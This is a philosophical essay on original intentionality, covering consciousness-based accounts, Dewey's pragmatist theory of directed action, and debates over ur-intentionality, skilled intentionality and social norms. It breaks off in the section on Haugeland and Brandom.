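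- *x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise.

Every sum Marta has done so far fits both plus and quus. For example, twenty plus thirty is fifty, and so is twenty quus thirty. But 68 plus 57 is 125, while 68 quus 57 is 5. When someone asks her for 68 plus 57, she says 125. What makes this the correct answer, given what she has meant by "plus" until now?

Her past answers don't settle whether she means plus or quus, because they fit both. Her training doesn't either, since her teachers rewarded only answers that fit both. Even if she was always disposed to answer 125, that wouldn't settle it, because she may also be disposed to forget to carry the one, and that doesn't make her wrong answers right. She also has no disposition to give the sum of numbers so long that she would die before she finished adding them.

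W. V. Quine had earlier made a similar point about a linguist who hears people say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The word might mean *rabbit* or *undetached rabbit parts*, since the two always occur together. Kriegel (2003), in *Is Intentionality Dependent upon Consciousness?*, notes that the difficulty extends to theories that appeal to information and function, because a brain state has the same causal, informational and teleological relations to rabbits as to their undetached parts.

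Horgan and Tienson reply that thinking that rabbits have tails feels different from thinking that collections of undetached rabbit parts have tail-subsets. They argue that the difference lies in more than the words that run through our heads, since the same words can feel different when we interpret them differently. "Visiting relatives can be boring" can be about guests or about going to see people, and "Time flies" can be a remark about time or a command to time insects in a race.

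Most people notice some difference when they switch from one reading to the other, but critics think mental images explain it, perhaps of an uncle on the sofa in one case and a long drive in the other. Even if understanding has a feel of its own, it is hard to see how a feeling could rule out quus. Whatever Marta feels when she thinks of addition lasts a moment, yet it would have to settle the right answer to infinitely many sums. Kripke remarked that if he had a special headache whenever he thought of the plus sign, it would not tell him whether to say 125 or 5. Defenders answer that grasping addition is unlike a headache because the experience of grasping it already includes *which* operation one grasps. They may be right, but they have only asserted that experience has the definite content we were trying to explain.

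Adam Pautz has objected that the argument is also in tension with physicalism. If the physical facts don't settle whether Marta means plus, but her experience does, then her experience must be something beyond the physical facts. A physicalist could say that her brain settles what she means because it produces the right experience. But then the physical facts do settle it, even if we can't see how. Kriegel adds that if some natural relation between brains and rabbits gives a conscious thought its content, we need a reason why the same relation couldn't give content to an unconscious state.

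### What a sleeper believes

At any moment, Marta is conscious of very few of the things she believes. In Searle (1990), in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, the answer to this problem is the *connection principle*: every unconscious intentional state must be accessible, at least in principle, to consciousness. His fuller argument of 1992 runs roughly as follows:

1. Every intentional state presents its object under some aspect. A man may want water without wanting H₂O.
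2. Facts about behavior and neurons, described as such, never amount to an aspect. Whoever looks for water is also looking for H₂O.
3. While a state is unconscious, it consists of nothing but activity and structure in the brain.
4. So the only thing that can make it a desire for water is its capacity to cause a *conscious* desire for water.

Searle applies this to a man in dreamless sleep who believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado. Nothing in the man's head is presenting Denver to him, but he has the belief because his brain can produce the conscious thought, much as a liquid in a closed bottle is poisonous because of what it would do to someone who drank it. If injury or repression prevents the thought from ever occurring, Searle says that the man still has the capacity but something is blocking it.

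On this view, the sleeper's belief has derived intentionality. Unlike the word on a shopping list, it doesn't need anyone to use or interpret it, and the thought it gets its content from would be the sleeper's own. Galen Strawson and Mendelovici prefer to say that the sleeper is not in any state with content and is merely disposed to get into one. This disagreement may be mostly about words, since both sides describe the same disposition. Kriegel later proposed that an unconscious state has whatever content a perfectly rational and fully informed interpreter would ascribe to it, whether or not such an interpreter exists. That makes the sleeper's belief more like the word on the shopping list, because its content depends on how it would be interpreted.

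Unconscious beliefs also have effects of their own, which Searle has more trouble explaining. Suppose Marta, on her way to the shop, turns left to avoid a closed street without thinking about the street. Her belief that it is closed seems to explain the turn. But if the belief's content is only a capacity to produce a conscious thought, and no such thought occurs, the content did not help cause the turn. In the same way, a liquid's being poisonous explains why someone who drank it died, but not why it stained the carpet. *Searle's unconscious mind* (2000) makes a similar objection, that unconscious states as Searle describes them lack the aspects they would need to play a part in psychological explanation. Searle could reply that neurons caused the turn and that we describe them by the thought they could have produced. But he would then have to give up his claim that unconscious beliefs can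 explain something only if we take them literally.

The principle has a more radical consequence for science. Linguists credit speakers with rules of grammar that no one can become aware of by introspection. Searle holds that these rules are not mental at all, and that there are only brain mechanisms and the useful patterns they produce. Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, reply that this depends on what it means for a state to be "in principle" accessible to consciousness. If it means only that we can imagine the state becoming conscious, linguists have no reason to object, since we can imagine a pill that lets us observe our own grammatical processing. If it means that the same state could have been conscious, the principle is doubtful. A word on the tip of your tongue has different effects from a word that has come to mind, so the two may not be the same state.

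Fodor and Lepore also complain that Searle never says why consciousness, rather than relative humidity, should make the difference. This is a little unfair, because an aspect is a way things are for someone, which has at least something to do with consciousness. But Robert Van Gulick suspected that Searle had built consciousness into the notion of an aspect from the start. If a dog's recognizing its owner by smell is enough for aspectuality, step 2 needs much more support.

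### Seeing without knowing it

Some people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but when pressed to guess what is there, they do much better than chance. Psychologists call this blindsight. The patients' guesses seem to depend on a state that carries content without any experience.

Searle regards blindsight as another case in which something blocks a state from becoming conscious, because a similar brain state in other people causes conscious seeing. Bourget and David Pitt suggest that we may have experiences we are unaware of. Coleman argues that the qualities that carry content can be unconscious. This would explain blindsight, but it would also mean that original intentionality doesn't require consciousness.

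The other option is to deny that unconscious perception is intentional. Kriegel considers a fish that detects a whale and flees. Perhaps nothing settles whether the fish's brain state is about a whale or about undetached whale parts. If so, the state might carry information, and explain why the fish fled, without having genuine intentionality.

Whether the fish represents whales or undetached whale parts matters less than it seems. If the fish flees from the shadow of a boat, neither is present, so its state is wrong on both interpretations. A state can therefore be indefinite about how it presents its object and still be definitely mistaken. Searle would say that there is no intentionality without a definite aspect, but we don't usually apply such a strict standard. The tribe with the word "glug" was talking about something, even if no fact settled exactly which gases the word covered.

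### Thoughts about democracy

Conscious thoughts about abstract matters raise a different difficulty. When Marta wonders whether democracy is in decline, she may hear the words in her head and picture a ballot box, but neither seems enough to make her thought be about democracy.

Strawson, Charles Siewert, and Horgan and Tienson hold that such thoughts have a rich feel of their own, beyond any words or images. Mendelovici once suggested a way to test this. A thousand-sided figure and a million-sided figure (a megagon) both look like circles. Suppose someone mistakenly uses the word "megagon" for thousand-sided figures. This person looks at a thousand-sided figure and thinks "That's a megagon", while you look at a million-sided one and think the same words. The images and words match, so any difference in feel would have to come from what each of you is thinking. It is far from obvious that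 there would be a difference, even though the two thoughts are about different shapes.

Brian Loar, Bourget and, in later work, Mendelovici accept that thoughts have a much thinner feel than this. For Loar, a thought gets most of its content from its connections with other states, and the whole network gets its content from experience. This is easier to believe, but it weakens the argument about quus. If the feel of Marta's thought is too thin to make it about addition, then her other states and their connections must do so, but the argument starts from the premise that functional connections can't make content definite. Loar could say that connections among *experiences* can make content definite even though other connections can't, but he would have to explain how they exclude quus.

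### Copying hieroglyphs

Even if consciousness is necessary for original intentionality, it might not be enough. Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, imagines a person who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without knowing what they mean. The copier is conscious and acting on purpose. An Egyptologist could read the result, but it means nothing to the copier. Krzanowski concludes that consciousness and purposeful procedure together do not guarantee meaning. He thinks the copier lacks a commitment to something that could be true or false.

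A defender of phenomenal intentionality can accept almost all of this. The theory is about the copier's own mental states, which have plenty of content, and doesn't imply that marks acquire a meaning whenever a conscious person draws them. The copier sees a bird-shaped sign as being to the left of a wavy line, and would be wrong if it were to the right. The copier also lacks the Egyptologist's experience of reading with understanding, which is different from looking at shapes. So the two differ in experience as well as in meaning, as Horgan and Tienson would expect.

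Krzanowski's case shows that a subject can be conscious and produce meaningful signs without understanding them. To show that consciousness is not enough for *any* content, he would need a conscious subject to whom nothing seems to be the case, perhaps a creature that felt only a vague warmth, located nowhere. It is hard to say what such a creature could be wrong about, but also hard to be sure that one is possible.

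### Which question comes first?

If the strong claim is true, we have to settle whether a system is conscious, or at least capable of consciousness, before we can settle whether it has original intentionality. Suppose biologists learned everything about how the honeybee's dance evolved and how other bees use it. On Millikan's theory, they would then know that the dance is about nectar, but on the strong claim they would still have to find out whether bees are conscious. If bees aren't, nothing in them is about nectar except in a derived or as-if sense.

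Under the weak claim, by contrast, biologists could credit bees with contents on the basis of function and leave the question of experience open.

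## How did Dewey explain the directedness of action?

John Dewey (1859–1952), an American philosopher and psychologist, began his account of directedness with what the whole creature is doing. Most theories of intentionality start instead with a state inside the creature, such as the firing of a toad's brain cells or an experience of a crooked picture, and ask what makes that state about something. Dewey was a leading pragmatist, which means roughly that he explained ideas by the difference they make to action.

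Dewey explained in some detail how actions come to have a direction, and some philosophers now use his work to argue that an action can be directed at something before anyone thinks or says anything about it. He did not use the term "original intentionality", however, and he might have rejected the question of where a mind gets its aboutness. In *The Need for a Recovery of Philosophy*, Dewey (1917) complains that philosophers wonder how a mind could ever know the world only because they have first placed the mind outside it. He says we could invent a similar puzzle about digestion by supposing that stomachs and food belong to different worlds.

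### The child and the candle

In the 1890s, psychologists often explained behavior by the reflex arc, in which a stimulus affects the senses, something happens in the brain, and a movement follows. A standard example, from William James, was a child who reaches for a candle flame and gets a burn. On the usual interpretation, the light is the stimulus to reach and the burn is the stimulus to pull back. Dewey, in *The Reflex Arc Concept in Psychology* (1896), accepts this as a rough description. But he argues that it cuts one activity into pieces and then makes a mystery of how they fit together. His own description goes like this:

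1. The child looks at the candle. This already involves moving the eyes, head and body, and these movements affect what the child sees. So the episode begins with an act of looking, not with a sensation of light.
2. The child reaches while still looking. Sight guides the hand, and without this guidance the reaching would be "for anything or nothing, not for the particular object seen". The reaching also guides the looking, because the hand will go astray if the eyes wander. Dewey calls the whole activity a coordination.
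3. The flame burns the child. This completes the activity and does not start a new one. The child can learn from the pain only because it belongs to the same episode as the looking and reaching. From then on, the child sees a light that means pain on contact.

Dewey concludes that "stimulus" and "response" name roles that events have in an activity, and that one event can have either role. Suppose the child has reached for several bright things. Some were fun to play with, some were good to eat, and one was a flame. When another bright thing appears, the child's hand stops halfway. Deciding whether to reach now means finding out what sort of light this is, so the child looks harder. The looking, which was the stimulus before, is now a response to the hesitation.

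The same noise is a different experience for someone reading a book, someone hunting and someone keeping watch alone at night. If the person on watch runs away, they keep listening as they run, and they run to get away from what made the noise. The running is therefore not just an effect of the noise, which is why Dewey thought "circuit" was a better word than "arc".

The essay doesn't explain what gives an activity its end. Dewey says we can speak of stimulus and response wherever a series of events serves some end. His examples include a plant producing seed and a self-binding reaper, a farm machine that cut grain and tied it into bundles. In a footnote, he adds that he isn't asking whether the purpose in such cases is real; it is enough that we regard the events *as if* they served one. But the reaper's purpose comes from the people who built and use it. Anyone looking for original intentionality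 in the child's reaching has to show that the child's case is different.

### Living things and what comes next

Dewey's later work suggests a difference between living and nonliving things. His 1917 essay starts from the fact that living things depend on surroundings that sometimes help and sometimes harm them. What happens next affects whether a creature survives, so events are either favorable or hostile to it. *Experience and Nature* (1925) compares living things with iron, which reacts with some substances and not others. Iron does nothing to remain iron instead of turning to rust, whereas a living body acts in ways that keep it going.

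In this respect the reaper is like the iron and unlike the child. But staying alive is a very general goal, and reaching for a candle is not an especially good way to achieve it. We still need to know what makes the reaching about the candle.

Dewey's explanation starts from his view that experience consists of doing things and undergoing the results, and is mainly directed toward the future. Philosophers had usually treated it as a record of what the mind has received. He thought that even someone who withdraws from the world like a clam is doing something to influence what happens next.

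Dewey distinguishes two ways of dealing with water. In the first, a thirsty person sees water and drinks it. The sight prompts the drinking, the water relieves the thirst, and the drinker takes no particular note of either. In the second, the drinker hesitates because the last drink from this well made her ill. She is now affected both by the sight of the water and by a forecast of what will happen if she drinks. According to Dewey, the water acquires meaning and becomes an object for her only at this point, and only now can she be right or wrong about it. He thinks we deal with most of what affects our senses in the first way.

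Dewey's account of error follows from this. A hallucination is in itself no more a mistake than a thunderstorm is. A man who takes his hallucination as a sign of illness and goes to a doctor has used it well. If he instead takes it as a sign that people are persecuting him, he is in error, because he expects consequences that would follow only if there were persecutors. Teleosemantics explains error by what a state did for a creature's ancestors, whereas Dewey explains it by what the creature expects.

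But an expectation of persecution is itself about persecution, so Dewey seems to have explained one case of intentionality by another. He says that expected consequences act as stimuli to present behavior, but consequences that have not happened, and may never happen, can't cause anything now. Something present has to stand in for them, and Dewey needs to say what it is without relying on a thought about the future.

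### Habits and targets

Habit, the subject of *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), is the best candidate for Dewey's explanation of the directedness of action. He thought of a habit as a readiness to notice certain things and deal with them in certain ways, not as mere repetition. A habit always involves a creature's surroundings. Breathing depends on air as well as lungs, and walking on the ground as well as legs.

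The results of past actions can affect present action through habit. A child who has been burned may hesitate in front of a flame without picturing the earlier burn or thinking that it could happen again. In simple cases, then, expecting a consequence might amount to having a habit that earlier consequences have shaped. This helps with the circularity, but it is less clear how habit could explain expecting something quite unlike anything in one's past. *The Pragmatic Intelligence of Habits* draws on Dewey for a related purpose, to explain how people can act intelligently out of habit even though such actions aren't standard examples of intentional action.

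Dewey also thought that aims grow out of activities. People threw and shot things before anyone had a target. They noticed the results, began to throw for the sake of those results, and then set up targets to make throwing and shooting more effective. This is a persuasive account of how target practice began, but someone who instinctively throws a stone at a wolf still throws it *at the wolf*, even without first planning to hit it. If so, an action can have a direction before it has an aim in Dewey's full sense.

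### What makes thinking mental?

Habits sometimes conflict, as when the child's hand stops halfway to the light. In *Essays in Experimental Logic* (1916), Dewey says that thinking begins this way, when a situation prompts two responses that a person can't carry out together. The person has to locate the trouble, think of a way to deal with it, and physically try it out. Thinking about the problem continues until an attempt works.

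Suppose a mechanic is trying to find out why a car won't start. She listens to the engine, disconnects a cable and touches the terminals with a meter. For Dewey, her hands and her meter are as much a part of her thinking as the changes in her brain. What makes the thinking mental is not some special material or process but the purpose for which she uses these things and the results that she gets. A worker on an assembly line might disconnect the same kind of cable with the same movement, and that movement would not be part of any thinking. (Dewey's remark about hands and tools has made him an ally for philosophers who believe that the mind extends beyond the body.)

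Dewey looked for the mark of the mental in the work a process does, whereas Brentano looked for it in the objects of mental phenomena. Dewey's answer doesn't by itself explain what gives anything original intentionality, because it relies on purposes, which are already directed at results. But it does imply that we shouldn't expect to find the explanation by examining the mechanic's brain alone.

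Dewey treated symbols in a similar way. A word or an algebraic sign is a particular thing, as concrete as a horse or a flyspeck. In another chapter of *Essays in Experimental Logic*, he writes that it is a symbol because it can guide operations that lead us to things that are not symbols. Marta's map does this when she follows it to the shop. Ideas also guide what we do and look for, with the advantage that we can change or drop them more easily than marks on paper. On this view, a written note and a thought differ less than they seem to if we assume that all meaning starts in the mind and then passes to the paper, because we use both to find our way to other things.

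In *Logic: The Theory of Inquiry* (1938), Dewey defined inquiry as the controlled transformation of an unsettled situation into a settled one. One of his examples is a fire alarm in a crowded hall. The people there do not know whether they will get out safely, but some facts are fixed, such as the locations of the fire and the exits. They can use these facts to form a plan, which they test by acting on it. Dewey insisted that the situation itself is doubtful, not just the people in it. He counted the people as part of the situation, and it is unsettled because what they should do there is unsettled.

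### Pointing at a flower

None of these examples depends on conversation, but *Experience and Nature* gives communication a central role. Dewey imagines that one person, A, points at a flower to ask another, B, to bring it. B has learned to respond to the flower as something that A wants, rather than just react to the moving hand, as an animal might. Both now take the flower in the same way, and each can act in anticipation of what the other will do next. For Dewey, meaning arises in shared activity like this and is never a private item inside a head. It is primarily a feature of behavior and secondarily a feature of objects.

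Dewey coined the word "body-mind" for what goes on when a living body takes part in communication. He used one word because he didn't think the mind was a second thing attached to the body. Dreon (2019) points out in *Framing cognition* that Dewey also preferred to think of "mind" as a verb. People mind their step, mind what someone tells them and mind the children, and in each case they are dealing with something around them.

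Animals without language do not have minds in this sense. Dewey allowed that they have feelings and respond differently to different things, but he held that they are not aware of meanings.

### Practical directedness

Philosophers have drawn from these texts an account of how an activity can be directed at an object without any description of it. Dewey never set it out as a definition, but it has two conditions:

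- *What the object affords organizes the activity.* An object affords whatever a creature can do with it, so a cup affords grasping. The term comes from the psychologist James Gibson, whose work pragmatism influenced.
- *The consequences correct the activity.* If things go wrong, the creature adjusts what it is doing, or does it differently next time.

Suppose a toddler reaches for a cup. Her hand opens to about the cup's width and follows the cup if it slides. If the cup is hot, she lets go and is more careful the next day. She can do all this without first thinking that there is a cup in front of her. It also seems natural to say that she is reaching for the cup and not for the pattern of light on her retinas, since she can grasp or spill the cup but not the light.

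This is a reasonable way to develop the candle example. The first condition resembles Dewey's claim that looking and reaching guide each other, and the second resembles his claim that the burn changes what the child sees. Dewey did not ask the further question of whether a creature that meets both conditions has original intentionality.

### Does directedness come before language?

Dewey's readers disagree about whether he believed in a bodily intentionality more basic than language and thought. Shaun Gallagher finds support for it in Dewey's work. As an enactivist, Gallagher thinks cognition arises from the brain, the body and their surroundings together, not from an internal model of the world. His *Pragmatic interventions into enactive and extended conceptions of cognition* (2014) holds that Dewey and other pragmatists already stated this view clearly. In a summary of his later book *Enactivist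 Interventions*, Gallagher describes non-derived intentionality as a matter of how we respond in action to events and other people. He identifies it with what phenomenologists, the philosophers who follow Edmund Husserl, call operative or bodily intentionality.

The term "bodily intentionality" comes from phenomenology, not from Dewey. But Gallagher, in *Phenomenology and Pragmatism*, sees a close match between the two traditions. The French phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty criticized the idea of stimulus and response just as Dewey had in 1896, apparently without having read him.

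The candle example is good evidence for Gallagher's reading. The child reaches for one particular thing, and Dewey explains this by describing how sight controls the hand, without mentioning an inner picture of the candle or any words for it.

The 1917 essay is less helpful to Gallagher, because Dewey says there that water becomes an object for someone only when she predicts what it will do. On that view, a thirsty person who simply drinks would not be directed at an object. Gallagher could reply that Dewey is talking about objects of *knowledge* and that the drinking is obviously directed at the water. That seems right, but it means Gallagher is applying the word "intentionality" to something Dewey described without treating it as a case of meaning, truth or error.

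Pierre Steiner doubts that Dewey believed in any basic intentionality of this kind. His *Not thinking about the same thing* argues that enactivists make intentionality a basic property of cognition, whereas pragmatism gives us reasons not to. According to his *Habits, Meaning, and Intentionality* (2020), Dewey thought that meaning depends on norms and occurs only in social and linguistic practices. We can describe habits as directed toward objects, but their directedness consists only in how norms organize our dealings with our surroundings, for example in inquiry. Similarly, a knight in chess may really threaten a bishop, but the threat consists only in the positions of the pieces and the rules.

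*Experience and Nature* strongly supports Steiner on meaning, since B learns what A's gesture means by taking part in a shared activity. Dewey's earlier texts fit Steiner's reading less well. In an example from 1896, a light can already mean play, food or a burn to a child, though nobody has told the child so. In 1917, Dewey suggests that we might define a mind by its ability to anticipate consequences and respond to them, a definition that does not mention language. He seems to have used "meaning" broadly at first and tied it to communication later. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from reading different periods of his work.

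Whether Steiner can count an animal's action as directed depends on what his norms require. If they require a community, then a cat stalking a bird is not directed at the bird. That would be a strange view to attribute to Dewey, whose *Logic* treats an animal's search for food as a forerunner of inquiry. If it is enough that the cat can succeed or fail in getting what it needs, then its stalking is directed, and Steiner is closer to Gallagher than he first appears. They would still disagree about whether thought and language rest on this directedness.

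Roberta Dreon's reading of Dewey casts doubt on the idea of a foundation. She emphasizes that he treated cognition as only one phase of experience, which occurs when habits fail and we have to work out what to do. Some enactivists, by contrast, say that every living system is cognitive, though they may just be using "cognition" for what Dewey called "experience". Dreon replies that this usage would make it hard to distinguish the times when we are working something out from the times when events just absorb or overwhelm us.

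She also argues that language and culture change how people perceive and move. If so, human beings do not have a purely bodily layer of directedness with thought added on top. For example, people made the toddler's cup for drinking, and the toddler learns how to hold it from adults, who also tell her when it is hot.

This fits Dewey's view better than a sharp division between bodily skill and language does, since he thought later experience transforms earlier activities. But those activities could still have had a direction before language. Learning to read music may change how a pianist hears a melody, though she could hear melodies before. Language might change a child's reaching in the same way, even if the child was already reaching for things without it. Dewey's remarks about animals suggest he would have accepted this, as long as nobody called the earlier reaching a case of meaning.

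## Is practical directedness original intentionality, or are social norms needed?

A toddler who reaches for a cup seems to be directed at it even if she has no word for it. Some philosophers think this directedness is original intentionality, and that all other intentionality developed from it. Others reply that she is only responding to the cup, and that nothing is really about anything until members of a community correct one another.

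### A target without a content

Steiner separates directedness from content, and applies the first to actions and whole creatures as well as to states. Anything that is directed at something has a *target*. "George Eliot wrote novels" and "Mary Ann Evans wrote novels" have the same target but different contents, so the two properties are not the same. It might still be impossible to have a target without a content. Many philosophers think so, for roughly this reason:

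1. Whatever is directed at an object is directed at it under some aspect.
2. An aspect is a way of presenting the object.
3. To present an object in some way is to have content.
4. So nothing has a target without having content.

Steiner answers that a creature can have a perspective on an object through what it is doing and what it needs, without describing the object to itself. For a toddler, a cup is something to grasp because her hand is ready to grasp it, and that readiness is neither true nor false. Steiner thinks philosophers have wrongly modeled everything else on sentences, which do need content.

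Hutto and Myin call directedness without content *ur-intentionality*, from the German prefix for what is earliest. They keep the part of teleosemantics that explains an animal's responses by their evolutionary history, and drop the claim that this history gives the responses content. A frog is directed at flies because catching flies kept its ancestors alive. It can go wrong by snapping at a pellet, but it has not represented anything falsely. Hutto and Myin therefore don't have to decide whether a state in the frog's brain means *fly*, *food* or *small dark thing*. All three descriptions fit the frog's target. In *The natural origins of content* (2015), Hutto and Satne likewise blame the failure of earlier theories on the assumption that all intentionality has content.

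Kiverstein and Rietveld (2015), in *The Primacy of Skilled Intentionality*, object that this makes most animals too simple. They start from skill. A girl who can't ride a bicycle may know that bicycles are for riding. Once she has learned, the pedals and handlebars give her possibilities for action, and she corrects her balance without thinking. Animals also respond to many such possibilities at once. A rabbit nibbling a carrot is already somewhat ready to run, and a rustle in the bushes makes the nearest hole more attractive than the carrot. Which possibility matters most depends on what the rabbit needs at that moment. Kiverstein and Rietveld call this *skilled intentionality*.

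Gallagher calls the directedness of bodily action *enactive intentionality*. In a 2012 paper, he and Katsunori Miyahara connected it with social life. Infants respond to the purposes in other people's movements long before they can attribute beliefs to anyone.

Robert Brandom uses the term *practical intentionality* for the way animals without language treat things as food, rivals or predators. In *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), he models it on a feedback loop that the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram had described in 1960. In their example, you hammer a nail by testing whether it is flush with the wood, hitting it if it isn't, and repeating until it is. The nail is part of the loop, so a full description of the activity has to mention it.

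| Account | What is directed | What makes it go well or badly |
|---|---|---|
| Ur-intentionality (Hutto and Myin) | The organism | What such responses did for its ancestors, and what it has learned |
| Skilled intentionality (Kiverstein and Rietveld) | The individual acting in its surroundings | How well it copes, given its needs and its kind's way of life |
| Enactive intentionality (Gallagher) | Bodily action, often with other people | How the action or the interaction turns out |
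| Practical intentionality (Brandom) | The activity as a whole | The test that ends the loop |

None of these accounts puts the directedness in a state of the brain, which is where most theories of content put it.

### Absent cats, twin cats and mistakes

Thoughts can be about things that are not there, they present their objects under one aspect rather than another, and they can be mistaken. If practical directedness has nothing like these features, there is little reason to call it intentionality.

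Suppose a dog called Fido chases a cat and ends up barking at a tree with no cat in it. Soutif and Márquez (2021), in *On Ur-intentionality*, use this stock example against Hutto and Myin. It is also a problem for Brandom's loop, which is supposed to include its object. Hutto and Myin can at least appeal to history. Fido inherited his chasing from wolves that chased prey, so it can be directed at prey even when none is present. Soutif and Márquez admit that dogs are an untidy example, because people bred them and most no longer eat what they chase. The appeal to history explains how Fido can be directed at a *kind* of thing, but not how he can be directed at a particular missing cat.

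A songbird is a harder case. A fledgling listens to an adult's song and may not sing for months. It babbles at first, then slowly brings its own song closer to the one it heard. A bird that can no longer hear never gets the song right. In an online exchange with Hutto and Myin, the neuroscientist Eric Thomson argued that the bird must have stored a representation of the adult's song, since it needs something to compare its own singing with. Myin replied that hearing the song changed the bird's brain in a way that affects its later learning, and that calling this change "stored information" adds nothing to the explanation.

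I think Thomson is right. The change in the bird's brain explains the learning because it matches one song and not another, and because the bird sings in a way that reduces the mismatch between its singing and the memory. If part of the memory faded, the bird could match its memory perfectly and still get that part of the song wrong. The memory would then be inaccurate, so it has content, even if the bird makes no claims about anything.

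The songbird is also evidence against Steiner's suggestion that a creature needs language to be directed at what is absent. He is more convincing about abstract and distant things. In an example he quotes from David Kaplan, Kaplan's color-blind dog can't think that Kaplan is wearing a red shirt, but a color-blind colleague can even think that Aristotle wore one, because the colleague has the words.

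Hutto and Myin's account has more trouble with aspects. Fido usually chases a cat called Tabby. One day the cat in the tree is her twin, Tibby, and Fido takes her for Tabby. On Hutto and Myin's account, his target is simply the cat that is there, so they seem unable to say that he mistook her for another. Soutif and Márquez object that Hutto and Myin deny aspects to basic minds only because they have decided in advance that such minds lack content. Hutto and Myin accept that things look or feel a certain way to an animal, but they deny that this amounts to content. Evan Thompson's review of their book suggests a way to develop this position. Thompson argues that an aspect can be a feature of an object that stands out because of what a creature can do, and need not be a description or picture inside the creature.

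To a frightened rabbit, its hole is a place to hide, and to a tired one it is a place to sleep. The rabbit deals with one hole under two aspects without needing descriptions. But Fido would bark at the cats Tibby and Tabby in the same way, so mistaking Tibby for Tabby makes a difference only if he expects something of Tabby in particular, such as her usual escape over the left-hand fence. If Tibby goes right, his expectation was wrong, and it is hard to see how an expectation could be wrong without content.

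Mark Rowlands goes further and argues that without aspects there are no targets. According to *The Emergence of Ur-Intentionality* (2024), he points out that the mechanism in a frog is related in the same way to flies, to temporal stages of flies and to undetached fly parts. This is Quine's problem about rabbits, but it is less serious here than it might seem, because a frog that snaps at a metal pellet has missed its target under all three descriptions.

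The remaining requirement is that a creature can go wrong by its own standard. Soutif and Márquez contrast a fuel gauge that reads "full" when the tank is nearly empty with a frog that snaps at a metal pellet. The gauge has a mechanical defect, whereas the frog's eyes are working properly. Fido's eyes and brain may also be working properly when he barks at the empty tree. Hutto and Myin would say that his chasing failed to do what it evolved to do. But it also fails to do this when a real cat outruns him, and then he isn't mistaken about where the cat is, as he was at the empty tree.

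Hutto and Myin can reply with their distinction between responses that are in line with the surroundings and responses that are not. Fido's pursuit of the real cat was in line with where the cat was, and his barking at the tree wasn't. This describes the difference well, but it is very close to saying that the pursuit rested on an accurate perception and the barking on an inaccurate one. Hutto and Myin can still insist, correctly, that Fido doesn't *claim* that there is a cat in the tree, but few defenders of animal content think that he does.

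Kiverstein and Rietveld do more to explain why the standard is the animal's *own*. When a weaverbird knotting grass into a nest finds a loose strip, it adjusts its work, so the bird itself reacts to the difference between doing it well and doing it badly. Heras-Escribano and de Pinedo, in *Are affordances normative?*, deny that affordances involve correctness, and hold that taking advantage of one becomes correct or incorrect only by social standards. They are right that a strip of grass that affords knotting can't be in error, but it doesn't follow that the bird can't be. A nest that falls apart is a failure for the bird whether or not other weaverbirds disapprove.

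### The thermostat and the homing missile

A thermostat tests a room's temperature, turns on the heat and tests again. A homing missile turns when the airplane it is following turns. Both fit Brandom's loop as well as a person using a hammer does. Kiverstein and Rietveld interpret ur-intentionality as a tendency to respond to particular triggers, and they raise the same difficulty for it, since missiles and thermostats also have such tendencies.

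The missile may be directed at the airplane without its directedness being *original*. If it hits a flock of geese instead, it has failed by its builders' standard. Hutto and Myin could therefore say that the missile got its target from its makers, while nobody gave the frog its target. This reply is consistent and follows from what "original" means, but most people feel that an animal differs from a missile in more than its history. There are three main proposals about what the further difference might be.

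Thompson stresses that living things produce and repair themselves, and that they adjust to conditions that are getting better or worse for them. The missile does neither, and it destroys itself when it succeeds. Thompson adds that an artificial system might someday qualify. Self-maintenance explains how things can go well or badly *for* an organism, but it sometimes gives the wrong standard for a particular act. A honeybee that stings a bear usually dies, but it has not made a mistake, because stinging protects the hive. To judge the sting correctly, we need to know what stinging did for earlier hives as well as what it does for this bee.

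Kiverstein and Rietveld hold that an animal is never quite in balance with its surroundings and is attracted to possibilities that would bring it closer to balance. A thermostat also reduces an imbalance, but it isn't harmed if the room stays cold, whereas a rabbit that doesn't eat will starve. The rabbit's need for food also helps to show when it has the wrong target. If it approaches a painted carrot, it has gone wrong because paint won't feed it, and this would be so even if no one had ever thought about rabbits.

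Flexibility and learning separate a rabbit from a simple thermostat, but only by degree. A thermostat responds to one thing in one way, whereas a rabbit can choose between going for a carrot and retreating to its hole, and can learn which gardens have dogs. Engineers could build a missile that chooses among several targets and improves with practice, but its successes would still count as successes only because of what its makers want.

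Looking for a single feature that every animal has and every machine lacks is therefore a mistake. Kiverstein and Rietveld discuss the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's example of a tick. The tick hangs from a branch until it smells the butyric acid on a mammal's skin, then lets go. When it lands on fur, it runs about until it finds warmth, then burrows. The tick has needs, but Kiverstein and Rietveld concede that its behavior might be no more than a set of triggered responses. A sophisticated missile is flexible but has no needs. The rabbit is a better candidate for original directedness than either, because it has needs and many ways of meeting them.

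Abramova and Villalobos (2015) describe ur-intentionality, or "directedness without content", as only an adaptive response to features of the environment, and they think Hutto and Satne have projected human aims onto other organisms. Coelho Mollo accepts ur-intentionality in bacteria but argues that perception is different. A bacterium responds to what happens at its surface, whereas a perceiving animal uses patterns in its sensory input to respond to things beyond its sense organs, so it can be right or wrong about them.

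Hutto and Myin answer that a living creature can adapt its behavior to a situation without representing it, and that this is more than reacting to a stimulus. We can test whether a creature does this by asking if we can predict more by treating its behavior as aimed at a target than by treating it as a response to a trigger. We learn no more about what bacteria with magnets inside them will do next by saying that they are aiming at the mud than by saying that they are following the magnetic field. But if a rabbit is making for its hole, we can predict that it will take another route when we block its path and stop running when it gets there. So the charge that the creature is only reacting to a stimulus is fair for bacteria, and perhaps for ticks, but not for rabbits.

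### Haugeland and Brandom on social norms

John Haugeland's essay *The Intentionality All-Stars* (1990) assigns theories of where intentionality comes from to positions on a baseball diamond. Philosophers at first base, such as Fodor, look for it in states inside the head. Dennett, at second base, looks for it in patterns in a whole creature's behavior. Those at third base, including Brandom, look for it in the practices of a community.

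The third-base account begins with conformism. Creatures that imitate one another and pressure anyone who behaves differently will in time develop settled ways of doing things. If they dig with a certain kind of stick and scold anyone who burns one, then the stick is *for* digging and burning it is wrong, though none of them had to think up a rule about sticks. Sounds can acquire a proper use in the same way. On this view, original intentionality belongs to the community's practice, and an individual's thoughts have content because the individual takes part in it.

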